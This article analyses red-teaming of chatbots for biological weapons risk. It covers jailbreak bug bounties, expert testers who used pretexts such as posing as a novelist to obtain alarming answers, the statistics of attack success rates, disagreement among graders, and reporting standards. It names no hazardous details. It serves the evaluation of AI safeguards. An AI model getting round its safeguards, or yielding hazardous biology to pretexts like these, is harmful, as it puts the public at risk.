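Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, compared with a maximum of $15,000 in its earlier programme for invited testers. The company moved to a continuing programme in May 2025, as it explains in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). Participants apply through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties, and get free access to a model with the same classifiers as Anthropic's most advanced public one. Anthropic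 supplies the dangerous questions, grades the answers for detail and accuracy using a private scoring guide, and alone decides what earns a reward.

These sums are small compared with what OpenAI pays for software security flaws. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports a top reward of nearly $172,000 for an exceptional critical flaw. The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI considers biology less important, because criminals also buy software flaws, which pushes up the price, and the two programmes ask for different kinds of work.

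The bounties barely cover the kind of test that Esvelt runs. A tester who posed as a novelist and received one alarming answer would not have found a universal jailbreak, and would probably earn nothing. A company could go a year without paying the full reward even while its chatbot gave too much detail to people who asked plainly and offered a respectable reason.

### Academics and journalists using public products

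People who test public products face the same safeguards as an attacker with an ordinary account. This is the main advantage of their work, since a hired expert may test a version that changes before release. Otherwise, they have the least access of any testers. They cannot turn off a classifier to see how the model responds without it, and the company can replace the model before anyone repeats the test.

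The company does not pay for this work or control the grading, although a tester may have other ties to the company, as Esvelt does. One of the outside experts The New York Times consulted called some of the chatbots' suggestions "remarkably creative and realistic". Google's own biologists reviewed Esvelt's conversations with Gemini and concluded that the information was public and not harmful. The two groups had no shared standard, so their disagreement is hard to settle.

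Outside testers can't order a company to fix its chatbot, but they can embarrass it by publicising flaws. Esvelt told The New York Times that companies cannot fix a problem unless an expert warns them about it. He and other scientists hope that public scrutiny will make the products safer, though they worry that an article could also help an attacker. Teran notes in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* that OpenAI monitors social media for reports of weaknesses so that it can fix them quickly. A tester who posts a finding there may get the problem fixed without contacting the company.

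### What protects the testers

A red-teamer's questions can look to the company exactly like preparation for a crime, so testers' best protection is to get permission in advance. Hired experts and independent evaluators get it through an agreement with the developer, and bounty hunters get it by being accepted into the programme. The permission is limited. Anthropic's participants, for example, may use their free access only for authorised red-teaming.

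People without an agreement may rely on a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Anthropic's May 2026 security bounty policy includes one. The company will generally presume that researchers are acting in good faith if they test only to find and report vulnerabilities, avoid causing harm and obey the law. They must also wait for the company's written confirmation before telling anyone else about a flaw, so a journalist could not publish a finding until then.

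This safe harbour probably does not protect someone who questions Claude under a pretext. The policy covers flaws in Anthropic's code and infrastructure, and excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers. Anthropic invites people to report those problems by email, but its legal promise does not clearly cover research into them. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher has acted in good faith. Even a clear promise would bind only Anthropic, so a prosecutor could still bring a case.

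Testers are probably more likely to lose an account than to be sued. The safe harbour does not cover bans, and account monitoring is designed to catch users who repeatedly ask about dangerous biology, as these testers do. A ban could end a study halfway through. An academic can reduce the risk by asking the company for permission first, but the company then knows who is testing it and may treat that account differently.

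Testers also need rules for handling the answers they receive, since a successful test can produce a dangerous document. Both companies' bounties rely mainly on secrecy. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. Anthropic lets participants say they took part, but they need its permission to disclose the questions, the jailbreaks or any details of the safeguards. Anthropic may also keep and use their submissions indefinitely. These rules keep hazardous material out of circulation, but they also prevent outsiders from checking how a company responded, and people disagree about whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

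SecureBio also withholds hazardous material, but it doesn't let the developer decide what counts as hazardous. It checks the material against the questions that BioTIER marks for refusal, or consults people in universities, civil society and government. When it removes something, it tells readers whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. Relman and Esvelt had to make such decisions themselves.

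## Three views of what these conversations mean

The companies and outside experts that The New York Times consulted disagreed about what the scientists' conversations show. Kevin Esvelt, David Relman and Cassidy Nelson, who works at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, believe the danger is real and the safeguards are weak. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reply that a convincing answer is far from enough to make a weapon. Academic critics of red-teaming give reasons to think that a handful of selected conversations can't support either conclusion.

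### A real danger behind weak safeguards

Put together, the statements of those who are alarmed make this argument:

1. Dangerous knowledge is scattered, and a chatbot can join it up in a single answer.
2. A chatbot also volunteers ideas that the user did not have.
3. People with laboratory skills may still lack a workable plan, and a chatbot can help them make one.
4. Current safeguards do not reliably prevent any of this.

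They conclude that chatbots already add to the risk of a biological attack and that companies should hold back much more than they do.

Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, disagrees with people who say that a search engine offers the same facts as a chatbot. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he sees a stark difference between getting everything in one reply and "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". On this argument, a chatbot can make an attack easier by bringing scattered facts together, even if none of them is secret.

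Relman's test is the best evidence that chatbots produce ideas that users didn't ask for. He found the "deviousness and cunning" of the answers chilling. An idea that was new to someone with his experience is probably new to some attackers too. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one of the seven outside experts, called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic".

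Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert who once worked in one of the most secure laboratories in the United States, also read the transcripts. He thought the conversations about logistics could help skilled biologists think up and refine a plan of attack. In his view, experienced people struggle to turn a virus into a weapon, but not necessarily to make one. There is some support for this in the case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which made a chemical weapon but planned its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway badly and killed far fewer people than it might have. Götting told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side less well than the laboratory side, which most tests of AI models focus on.

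Nelson compared the models' safeguards to "a flimsy wooden fence". The newspaper printed her remark just after describing how a standard jailbreak had worked on ChatGPT. Another biosecurity specialist, Nikki Teran, a consultant to NTI, praised OpenAI's approach to the biological risks of ChatGPT Agent as thoughtful and proactive. They may both be right, since Teran was writing about one product at its launch and Nelson was talking about the leading models in general. But even well-designed safeguards are not very reassuring if a known jailbreak gets through them.

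Esvelt proposes limiting more biological information to approved users. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, would go further for some subjects. He suggests leaving the microbiology of infectious disease out of a model's training data. He accepts that this would make models less useful for some research, but thinks it would also make them very hard to misuse.

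This argument is most vulnerable on the question of who was using the chatbot. Esvelt is not a typical user, and one of his own experiments shows how much that can matter. In late 2024 he co-authored a report, not yet public, on a biological threat that few scientists had recognised. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) describes asking twelve people with graduate training in biology to work out the consequences of that threat in an hour. Ten could use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as the web, and two had only the web. On a rubric based on the report, the Claude users averaged about 28 points out of 100 and the web-only users about 43, which was not a significant difference. An old magazine article on the subject scored 36.

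Then Esvelt questioned the same model himself, trying not to give anything away, and its summary scored 80. The other biologists had mostly accepted the model's first, mistaken assertions. Esvelt knew what the real problem was and did not pursue the model's irrelevant ideas. A smaller model scored only 5, even when he asked the questions. So an alarming conversation with Esvelt may reveal little about what another biologist would get from the same chatbot, let alone a novice.

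Esvelt instead proposes that models pass through stages. At first, a model can't reason about a new threat no matter who helps it. Later it can do so with help from someone who already understands the threat, then from other experts, and finally from unskilled people. If that is right, an expert's conversation gives early warning of what others will soon be able to obtain, so the company has time to act. This is a good reply, but the evidence for it is thin. The experiment covered one threat and a dozen people, Claude graded the answers, and Esvelt admits that he may have unintentionally passed hints to the model. No model in the study had reached the later stages. Esvelt also discloses in the study that he co-founded SecureBio, so his warnings and its tests are not wholly independent sources of concern.

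A second difficulty is that people with the skills for an attack hardly ever attempt one. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown's CSET observes that people who have the skills don't necessarily want to use them this way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries instead that AI might give malicious people of average ability the intelligence they lack. There could be many more of these people than skilled attackers. But the transcripts are better evidence that chatbots help skilled biologists, as in Kuhn's view, than that they help amateurs.

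People who are alarmed can answer that even a small chance matters when an attack could kill millions. Most experts told The New York Times that a major biological catastrophe remains unlikely. That is compatible with what dozens of them said, that AI and other recent technologies had meaningfully raised the risk. Nelson and Rose also warn in *Report launch* that without a calibrated understanding, people may overstate threats from AI and biology as easily as they overlook them.

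### Plausible text is not the ability to act

The companies stress the difference between reading about an attack and carrying one out. All three told the newspaper that the conversations lacked the detail a person would need to cause harm. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford made the same point more generally in the remark about plausible-sounding text. Google added that its answers to Esvelt were public information and came from an earlier model.

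The argument also depends on how hard it is to carry out written instructions in a laboratory. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan who once worked in a Defense Department laboratory, thinks the gap between text and action is very large. He compares viruses to the world's finest clocks and asks whether a do-it-yourself enthusiast could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina grants that AI speeds up reading, design and the planning of experiments, but says that a person will still have to grow and handle the organism for the foreseeable future.

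Some evidence supports the companies. Google and Anthropic have both asked experts to coax their models into helping with biological threats. According to Transformer, the models generally made experts' research faster but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out detail and giving poor strategic advice. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that quite a few scientists also think existing measures against AI-designed weapons are sufficient.

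If the conversations add little danger, restricting chatbots because of them would do more harm than good. Sceptics told the newspaper that limits on biology could hold back new drugs. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford, is one of the scientists who see a "tremendous upside". He works with Evo, an AI model that learns from genetic sequences the way a chatbot learns from text. His team used it to design new viruses that infect only bacteria. The New York Times (2026) reported in August that the researchers made 285 of the designs and that 16 produced working viruses. Doctors already use viruses to carry genes into the cells of people with genetic disorders, so being able to design them could be valuable. Hie says that Evo's latest version can design proteins to fight cancer, and that it might also invent new toxins.

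Hie's example doesn't support leaving everything open, however. He and his colleagues excluded viruses that infect humans, along with similar viruses of animals, plants and fungi, from Evo's training data and still got a useful result. Hanke called the exclusion commendable because researchers get no guidance on what they should do, and he sees a "huge disconnect" between the speed of the science and the slow work of governing it. The benefits count only against broad restrictions that keep ordinary scientists from getting answers to ordinary questions.

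The companies' case is weakest where the user already has laboratory skills. Palacios, whose watch comparison supports the companies, told the newspaper that he was concerned about AI in the hands of experienced people. The scientists in Anthropic's five cases were experienced, and according to Portside one case may have been linked to a state or military research group. Jetelina is right that the model only sped up their thinking, but that may be the help people want when they don't need to be taught laboratory technique.

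Calling the information public doesn't settle much either, because Götting's argument was about the work of finding and combining public facts. Google says its newest models refuse some of these requests, so it evidently thinks some answers are worth withholding. A company can block requests as a precaution, so this isn't an admission of danger, but it is somewhat at odds with the claim that nothing in the conversations would have helped anyone.

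Google says its newer models are safer, while Anthropic offers users an older model when the current one declines a request. Each company could be right about its own products, since a new model may both know more and refuse more. Neither position is reassuring about models in general, and older versions often stay available after a company tightens the safeguards on a new one.

OpenAI's reply concerned only one ChatGPT conversation, but Wilkins, in *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, presents it as a verdict on expert testing in general. The same article quotes a 2025 RAND report, which found that models released in 2024 "can meaningfully contribute to biological weapons development".

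The companies are often less reassuring when they aren't answering a reporter. In January 2026 Amodei called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about". A month earlier, OpenAI had described its GPT-5.2 model as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. Sanderford acknowledged that AI poses risks, and said that Anthropic accepts some over-refusal out of caution. These conversations may have been harmless even if the next model might not be. But outsiders have only the companies' word that the conversations were harmless, and the companies have products to sell. Gounder adds that Anthropic blocked its five suspicious users even though no law required it to.

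### Only designed tests can decide

Matthew Walsh (2024) and the academic critics of red-teaming were writing about earlier exercises, but their objections also apply to the conversations of 2026. A tester who picks out a few transcripts, without counting failures or including a comparison group, also decides what they will seem to show. A reassuring result from a short, narrow or badly designed test is no more reliable. Neither kind of evidence is enough to conclude that chatbots are dangerous or safe, which would take a test with a stated question, a comparison and a full record of the results.

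In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined how companies and others carry out this testing. They studied six exercises, including those on GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found that the results depend on who does the testing. Crowdworkers with little time tended to return to subjects where a harmful answer was easy to get and avoid harder ones. Experts chose different problems and explored them in more depth. In a later experiment, Feffer and colleagues found that the instructions matter too.

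The 2024 review also found no common standard for reporting. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful answers. All six revealed problems, but no developer withheld its model as a result. Feffer and colleagues think red-teaming has some use, but they say that treating it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Harvard's Belfer Center similarly calls company red-teaming useful but unstandardised and vulnerable to competitive pressure.

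Companies and researchers often rank models by attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce a forbidden answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such rankings compare unlike things. They liken this to judging a new medical treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the three-year rate of an old one. If one tester counts a single attempt and another counts the best of fifty, their percentages measure different things. A fair comparison needs the same kind of attempt and a sound way of judging which answers are harmful.

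Walsh was equally strict about reassuring results. Two early experiments, by RAND and OpenAI, found that chatbots gave people little or no help in planning a biological attack, but he considered neither conclusive. He wanted researchers to name the chatbots they use, check whether a result holds for other models and scenarios, and study why a plan fails as well as how it scores. He also warned that people will distrust the result when an AI company pays for a study of its own product.

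The demand for better tests has two weaknesses. First, in all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, informal red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Second, some claims need only one good example, so a control group would add nothing to the transcript in which ChatGPT broke its own stated limit.

The other weakness is that a designed test may never settle the cases people fear most. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer either at some rate p or at half that rate, and a tester wants to know which. Each harmless reply makes the higher rate slightly less likely. After n harmless replies in a row, the odds on the higher rate have changed by a factor of

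((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ.

Suppose someone starts out thinking the two rates equally likely and runs a test of 520 prompts. If p is one in a hundred, a clean result lowers their belief in the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If p is one in a thousand, their belief falls only to about 44%, so the test provides almost no information. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds once p falls below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that dangerous biological answers are that rare, since nobody has measured the rate, but if they are, a bigger question set won't help. A test that usually succeeds against an unsafe model and seldom against a safe one would help. A skilled expert might provide such a test, but someone would first have to measure how often that expert gets alarming answers from safe models.

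Laboratory trials are also slow and expensive, and a company may have replaced the model by the time the results appear. Until then, even a decision to change nothing depends on a guess about how dangerous the answers are.

### The four questions that divide them

Relman concluded after one evening that a model would help plan an attack. Feffer's objections suggest that one tester's session is too little evidence for that conclusion.

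Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, thinks safeguards can't judge the person asking from the request alone and, like Esvelt, would reserve sensitive answers for verified users. How much that would hinder scientists depends on how well companies can recognise them.

Kuhn thinks the chatbots' answers could help a skilled person plan, while Sanderford thinks they fall far short of what a person would need. Both might change their minds if someone established how much of the difficulty of making a weapon comes from knowledge and how much from laboratory skill. Portside lists this among the field's big unanswered questions.

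Esvelt and Relman withhold details that might help an attacker, and few people would object. The companies say the conversations were harmless, but hardly anyone can check that claim without the missing details.

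## What one conversation can and cannot prove about a chatbot

A single dangerous answer proves that a chatbot can give one, but not how often it does. ChatGPT broke its own stated limit once with Kevin Esvelt, and it might do so in half of such conversations or in one of a thousand. Estimating the rate requires a count of attempts, which The New York Times did not report. As Kaur notes, a failure that someone has reproduced is strong evidence that the model is capable of it. Even a long series of refusals can't show that the model is incapable of failing, because failures may be rare.

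### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same question can bring a refusal one day and an answer the next. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of tries and that each try is independent of the others. The chance of seeing at least one failure in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails 2% of the time, a tester who tries fifty times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting at least one alarming transcript. The same tester would almost certainly get one from a model that fails 20% of the time, usually within the first few tries. If each tester publishes only the failure, readers cannot tell the two models apart.

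If a chatbot refuses all fifty tries, its failure rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. That limit is the p for which (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, and dividing three by the number of tries approximates it (statisticians call this the rule of three). Fifty refusals in a row therefore don't rule out a failure rate of 2%. Kaur calculates that 520 harmless replies would lower the limit to 0.57%, or about one in 174. A tester who wants a 95% chance of catching a fault that appears in 1% of answers needs 299 tries.

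One failure in fifty tries also gives only a rough estimate of the true failure rate, which could be anywhere from about 0.05% to more than 10%.

Kaur also gives an example where one dangerous answer is reassuring. Suppose a tester makes 520 tries, gets one failure, and wants to know whether the model's failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. The tester should expect about five failures at 1%, and two or three at 0.5%. A single failure is nearly seven times as likely at the lower rate, so the result favours that rate. Anyone who saw only the failed transcript would conclude that the higher rate was more likely.

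All this assumes that the trials are independent, but the questions within a conversation are not. By Kaur's reckoning, an expert who asks a hundred questions, choosing each one in light of the last answer, has run one trial. David Relman's whole evening therefore counts as one trial. For a second, someone would have to start again from the beginning, preferably a different person.

Lists of similar questions have a milder version of this problem. Suppose the fifty tries are five groups of ten near-paraphrases, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction divides fifty by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 26 independent tries. The limit after a clean run then rises from 6% to roughly 11%.

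Testers also have to say what they are counting. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. But it sampled five answers to each prompt, and Kaur notes that for one of the four prompts, only about half the answers were harmful. The rate per answer, which matters more to users, can't be calculated from what Anthropic published. If a model fails on 2% of single tries, a tester who counts any failure in fifty tries as a successful attack will report a success rate of 64%. This is one reason Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparing such figures across studies.

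Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much chance affects refusals. He put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each under different settings. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the response varied among refusal, partial answer and full answer. In the one model he examined closely, responses to requests for copyrighted text were by far the least consistent, probably because it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them. Requests with plainly dangerous words were refused more consistently. The models were much smaller than the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, so the percentages may not apply to those products. But a single refusal from any model is weak evidence that it will refuse next time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about repeating an unchanged request.

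### How much an expert's session is worth

Relman and Esvelt choose their questions deliberately, and a skilled tester can learn more in one session than from thousands of tries with a fixed list. How much more depends on how often the same tester would get an alarming answer from a model with good safeguards. Such a model can seem dangerous if its answer sounds dangerous but is wrong, or if the tester unknowingly supplies the crucial idea, as Esvelt admits he may have done in his own experiment with Claude.

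Kaur gives the example of a hypothetical expert who gets hazardous answers from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If a model is initially thought equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, one success raises the probability that it is unsafe from 50% to 90%, and one failure lowers it to 10%. A failure provides about as much evidence as 4,400 harmless replies to a fixed question set, if the fault being sought appears once in a thousand answers. If the expert instead got hazardous answers from 85% of acceptable models, a success would raise the probability only to about 51%.

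Nobody has published either rate for Relman or Esvelt. Measuring both would require a positive control (a model already known to have the dangerous ability) and a comparison model that experts agree is acceptable. Kaur says laboratories routinely build positive controls but almost never report how often their testers identify them. Until someone publishes these rates, readers who trust Relman's alarm are relying on his reputation, which is reasonable but makes it hard to estimate how likely he is to be right.

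### What the published conversations leave out

Attempts that produced nothing rarely reach the public. If a hundred specialists each hold one conversation with a model that fails 2% of the time, about two of them will have something to show a reporter. No journal or newspaper collects the results of the other 98.

The scientists and reporters had good reason to favor striking conversations when choosing which successes to publish, but Esvelt withheld the ones he considered most hazardous. The published examples may therefore make failures look more common than they are and less serious than the worst ones were.

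A transcript also has no comparison group. The scientist in the Midwest could have asked a colleague to attempt the same task with an ordinary search engine, and someone else to grade both documents. Without such a test, experts can't settle how much these answers add to public information.

Other scientists would normally settle such doubts by repeating the test, but the exact questions from most of these conversations are secret. Outsiders can test the same product only with questions of their own. If the chatbot refuses to answer, they can't tell whether the company has fixed the fault, their different wording caused the refusal, or it happened by chance.

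### Graders who disagree about the same answer

The person who judges whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous is often the same person who tried to get a dangerous answer. Relman and Esvelt both judged their own conversations before anyone else saw them. The newspaper improved on this by consulting seven other experts, but the article doesn't mention giving them any harmless conversations for comparison. Experts who expect every answer to be alarming may be quicker to grade it as dangerous. A fairer method would mix chatbot answers with passages from textbooks and published papers, remove the labels and ask the experts to grade them all.

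Graders can also disagree because they apply different definitions of a harmful answer. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition, while 23 gave none. They then applied eight automated graders from those papers to the same set of answers from two models. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the answers by hand. By those labels, the first model failed 4.2% of the time and the second 5.0%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The automated graders gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. One rated the first model more than twice as vulnerable as the second, and another gave the reverse result.

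All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. They disagreed on the other 112, which included most of the answers the researcher had labelled harmful (39 of 48).

Wan and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to graders using different standards. Some judge whether the model did what the user requested, and others judge whether the result could cause harm. The dispute over ChatGPT's analysis for Esvelt mixes the two standards, because the model did what he asked but OpenAI denied that the result was harmful.

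A grader's expertise has limits too. The researcher who labelled the answers could tell whether computer code would work, but couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Similarly, a virologist can check a laboratory step but may know little about the logistics that worried Jens Kuhn, so an answer covering both needs more than one kind of grader.

### How instructions change what testers find

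Testers find more of some faults than others partly because of what they were told to look for. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automated attackers, and found that the instructions varied in thirteen ways. The review couldn't show whether these differences affected the results, because the exercises also differed in almost everything else.

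The researchers ran an experiment in which only the instructions changed. They took the real instructions from five exercises, run by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, and had an AI model rewrite them for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. Another copy of the model followed each version to produce 100 attacks on each of five open models. Of these 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. A separate AI model graded every answer.

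The attacks succeeded about 14% or about 22% of the time, depending on a single feature of the instructions. The kind of harm that the instructions named mattered nearly as much as the model under test. Changing the harm shifted the odds of a failure by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model. The main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a leading commercial model, once as the attacker and once as the target.

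The attackers in this experiment were programs, and a virologist with thirty years' experience may follow a brief less closely than a program does. Some features of the instructions also appeared together in the original texts, so their separate effects are uncertain. Even so, a company that hires an expert usually writes the brief, and an expert whose brief never mentions crops is unlikely to find a fault in how a model answers questions about crop disease. If the expert finds little, readers need to see the brief before they credit the model, and The New York Times did not publish Relman's brief.

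### BioTIER and the range of refusal rates

Unlike a single conversation, a fixed set of questions lets testers count how often a model answers or refuses. The most thorough public set for biology is SecureBio's *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), published in July. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions, and each question had to win consensus approval in three rounds of expert review. A model should refuse to answer 398 of them for ordinary users. The other 144 are harmless, but many come close to dangerous subjects to test whether a model can tell the difference.

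Marshall and colleagues put every question to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each, and collected more than 280,000 answers. They counted a block by the developer's filters as a refusal, but did not count a full answer with a warning attached as one. Where the filters let a question through, three AI models voted on whether the answer contained what the user had asked for, and they were unanimous about 96% of the time.

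The share of hazardous questions correctly refused ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% across models, so a conversation with one chatbot is weak evidence about chatbots in general. Only ten of the 398 hazardous questions were refused by every model in at least seven of the ten runs.

The most cautious models also refused more harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest score on hazardous questions, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. Most of the other top scorers still answered over 85%, and the strictest models mainly declined the harmless questions closest to dangerous subjects. These refusals might have been noticed by a public-health official asking about outbreaks, but seldom by a student asking about cell division.

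Ten runs are a small sample for any one question. By the same arithmetic as before, a model that refuses a question all ten times could still answer it up to about a quarter of the time. BioTIER's precision comes from combining thousands of answers, so it measures a model's general behaviour much better than the risk from a particular question.

Each test consists of one message and one reply. BioTIER doesn't include follow-up questions, jailbreaks or languages other than English, so a model with a high score could still comply with harmful requests in a longer conversation. BioTIER also doesn't check accuracy. A model that confidently gives a wrong answer gets the same score as one that gives a correct protocol, which can make a model that answers freely but inaccurately look more dangerous than it is. Marshall and colleagues say the scores set an upper limit on how much information a user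 could get but don't show how much that information would help.

Besides Esvelt's tie to SecureBio, BioTIER is also linked to another critic of current safeguards, Cassidy Nelson, whom Marshall and colleagues thank for reviewing their work. Several AI companies helped pay for its development, though the funders had no say in the questions or the analysis. None of this makes the counts wrong, but which questions a model should refuse is a matter of judgement, and people who see the risk differently might choose different ones.

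### Safeguards that change after launch

Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models on 2 July 2026, weeks after their first runs, using the same questions and grading. One model's score hardly changed. The other three scores changed by 12, 15 and 28 percentage points, with two of those models answering more of the hazardous questions than before. Each score is based on so many answers that changes of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance.

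The largest change was an improvement in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which went from refusing 45.5% of the hazardous questions to 73.5%, while still answering almost as many of the harmless ones. In the first run, the model itself wrote all of the refusals. In the second, nearly all of them came from a block outside the model, so Google had probably added or tightened a filter. A scientist who published a conversation from the first run would have been describing a product that had changed by July.

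SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models stayed steady between early October and early November, with two exceptions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless questions on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones. Another company's model dropped from refusing 88.5% of the hazardous questions to about 80%. In both cases the change came from blocks outside the model, which a company can adjust without releasing a new version.

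Even an evaluator like SecureBio, which asks companies for pre-release versions as close as possible to the ones customers will use, can't foresee such adjustments, and the documents companies publish at launch can't account for them. A conversation is therefore useful evidence only if the report of it gives the exact date as well as the model's name. The July result supports Google's claim that its newer models are safer, but the two models that became more permissive are a reason to check such claims again later.

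### What informal probing finds

Despite these faults, informal probing can find failures that question sets miss because nobody thought to ask about them. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes red-teaming from fixed tests partly by the live exchange between expert and model, and partly by its use in exploring new risks.

The published conversations revealed behavior that some tests would have missed. BioTIER would have marked ChatGPT's refusal of Esvelt's request as correct and moved on to the next question. The fault appeared only because Esvelt kept talking. BioTIER's graders look only for what the user requested, so the ideas a chatbot volunteered to Relman would not have affected its score. A test that sends questions to one model at a time would also have missed Claude's offer to transfer the newspaper's reporters to an older model.

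An expert can also notice that an answer is dangerous for a reason that isn't in any scoring guide. This is the best argument for continuing to hire people like Relman even if question sets become much better. New models have new abilities, and someone has to discover them before anyone can write questions about them.

Repeated trials can measure how often a behavior found in one conversation occurs. In the ChatGPT case, a researcher could take the conversation up to the point just after the refusal, send the same next message to the same version fifty times, and count how often the model complies. Fifty runs would cost very little and would give an estimate with a known margin of error. Repeating the test with a different pretext, and with none, would show whether the cover story affected the result. OpenAI could also run the same test after a fix to see whether the fix worked.

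### What a report of a conversation should disclose

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether a company's biological safeguards work or to compare them between models. The nearest thing to a reporting standard is the list of 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They wrote the list for question sets, but much of it also applies to conversations. NTI similarly treats any result as applying only to the system and procedure tested, so a report has to describe both.

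Companies themselves often don't report the exact numbers of failures and tries. In nine public safety documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both.

For a conversation, the following details matter most:

| What to disclose | What readers can then judge | What The New York Times gave |
|---|---|---|
| Product, exact version and date | Whether the safeguards have since changed | Products, except Relman's; few versions or dates |
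| Safeguards switched on | Whether an ordinary user would get the same answer | Public products, except Relman's |
| Number of attempts and refusals, and when the tester decided to stop | How common the failure is | Nothing |
| The tester's instructions, pretext and messages | How much the tester contributed | Esvelt's pretexts, without matching them to answers; short passages |
| Graders' expertise, their definition of harm and what they knew beforehand | Whether other experts would agree | Seven experts, some by name; no definition |
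| Result of the same task with a search engine | What the chatbot added | Nothing |
| The tester's ties to companies and campaigns | Whether the tester gains from one result | Esvelt's consulting work and his views on restrictions |

Some of these gaps are understandable because the newspaper was writing for the public, not a scientific journal. The missing number of attempts is the most damaging gap, and it would have been among the easiest to fill because publishing it would not help an attacker. A tester who has lost count can say so, and can at least report whether the answer came on the first try or after hours of trying.

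Instructions and full transcripts are harder to publish. When publishing the exact instructions would be risky, Feffer and colleagues suggest describing them along their thirteen dimensions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing that body's statement alongside the results. If Relman's agreement had allowed it, such an institute could have read his transcript and confirmed, without naming the pathogen, how many questions the chatbot refused, whether the biology was correct and whether the company's later changes stopped it from giving the same answers.

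## Can safeguards tell a real novelist or virologist from a pretended one?

Kevin Esvelt tried his pretexts on chatbots that could not verify them. A safeguard that reads only the conversation can assess the request, but it has little evidence of who is making it. This hardly matters for novelists, because a convincing scene doesn't need a working method. A virologist often does need one, and an impostor would ask for the same thing.

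### Why a stated identity is weak evidence

It takes one line of typing to claim to be a novelist, and the line costs a liar no more than it costs an honest person. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, shows how little such a line is worth. Let the odds be the number of honest users for each dishonest one. Then

odds after the story = odds before the story × (share of honest users who tell it) / (share of dishonest users who tell it)

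A story that honest and dishonest users tell equally often doesn't help to distinguish them, however detailed it is. Suppose 999 honest people ask a certain question for every one who means harm, and 5% of each group say they are writing a novel. The likelihood ratio, which is one group's rate of telling the story divided by the other's, is 0.05/0.05, or 1, so the odds that a user who tells it is honest stay at 999 to 1.

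If only 1% of the dishonest users claimed to be novelists, the ratio would be 5 and the odds would rise to 4,995 to 1. A developer might then reasonably relax the safeguards a little for novelists. But once people learned that the chatbot gave novelists more information, dishonest users would start claiming to be novelists, and the ratio would fall back to 1 or below.

A person's later requests can be better evidence than their stated occupation. Few novelists would spend an hour correcting a laboratory procedure for a thriller, but this is normal work for a virologist. A chatbot can therefore accept every novelist's claim, help with the scene and still withhold the method. This is harder with virologists, whose legitimate work can require the method itself.

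### When almost everyone who asks is honest

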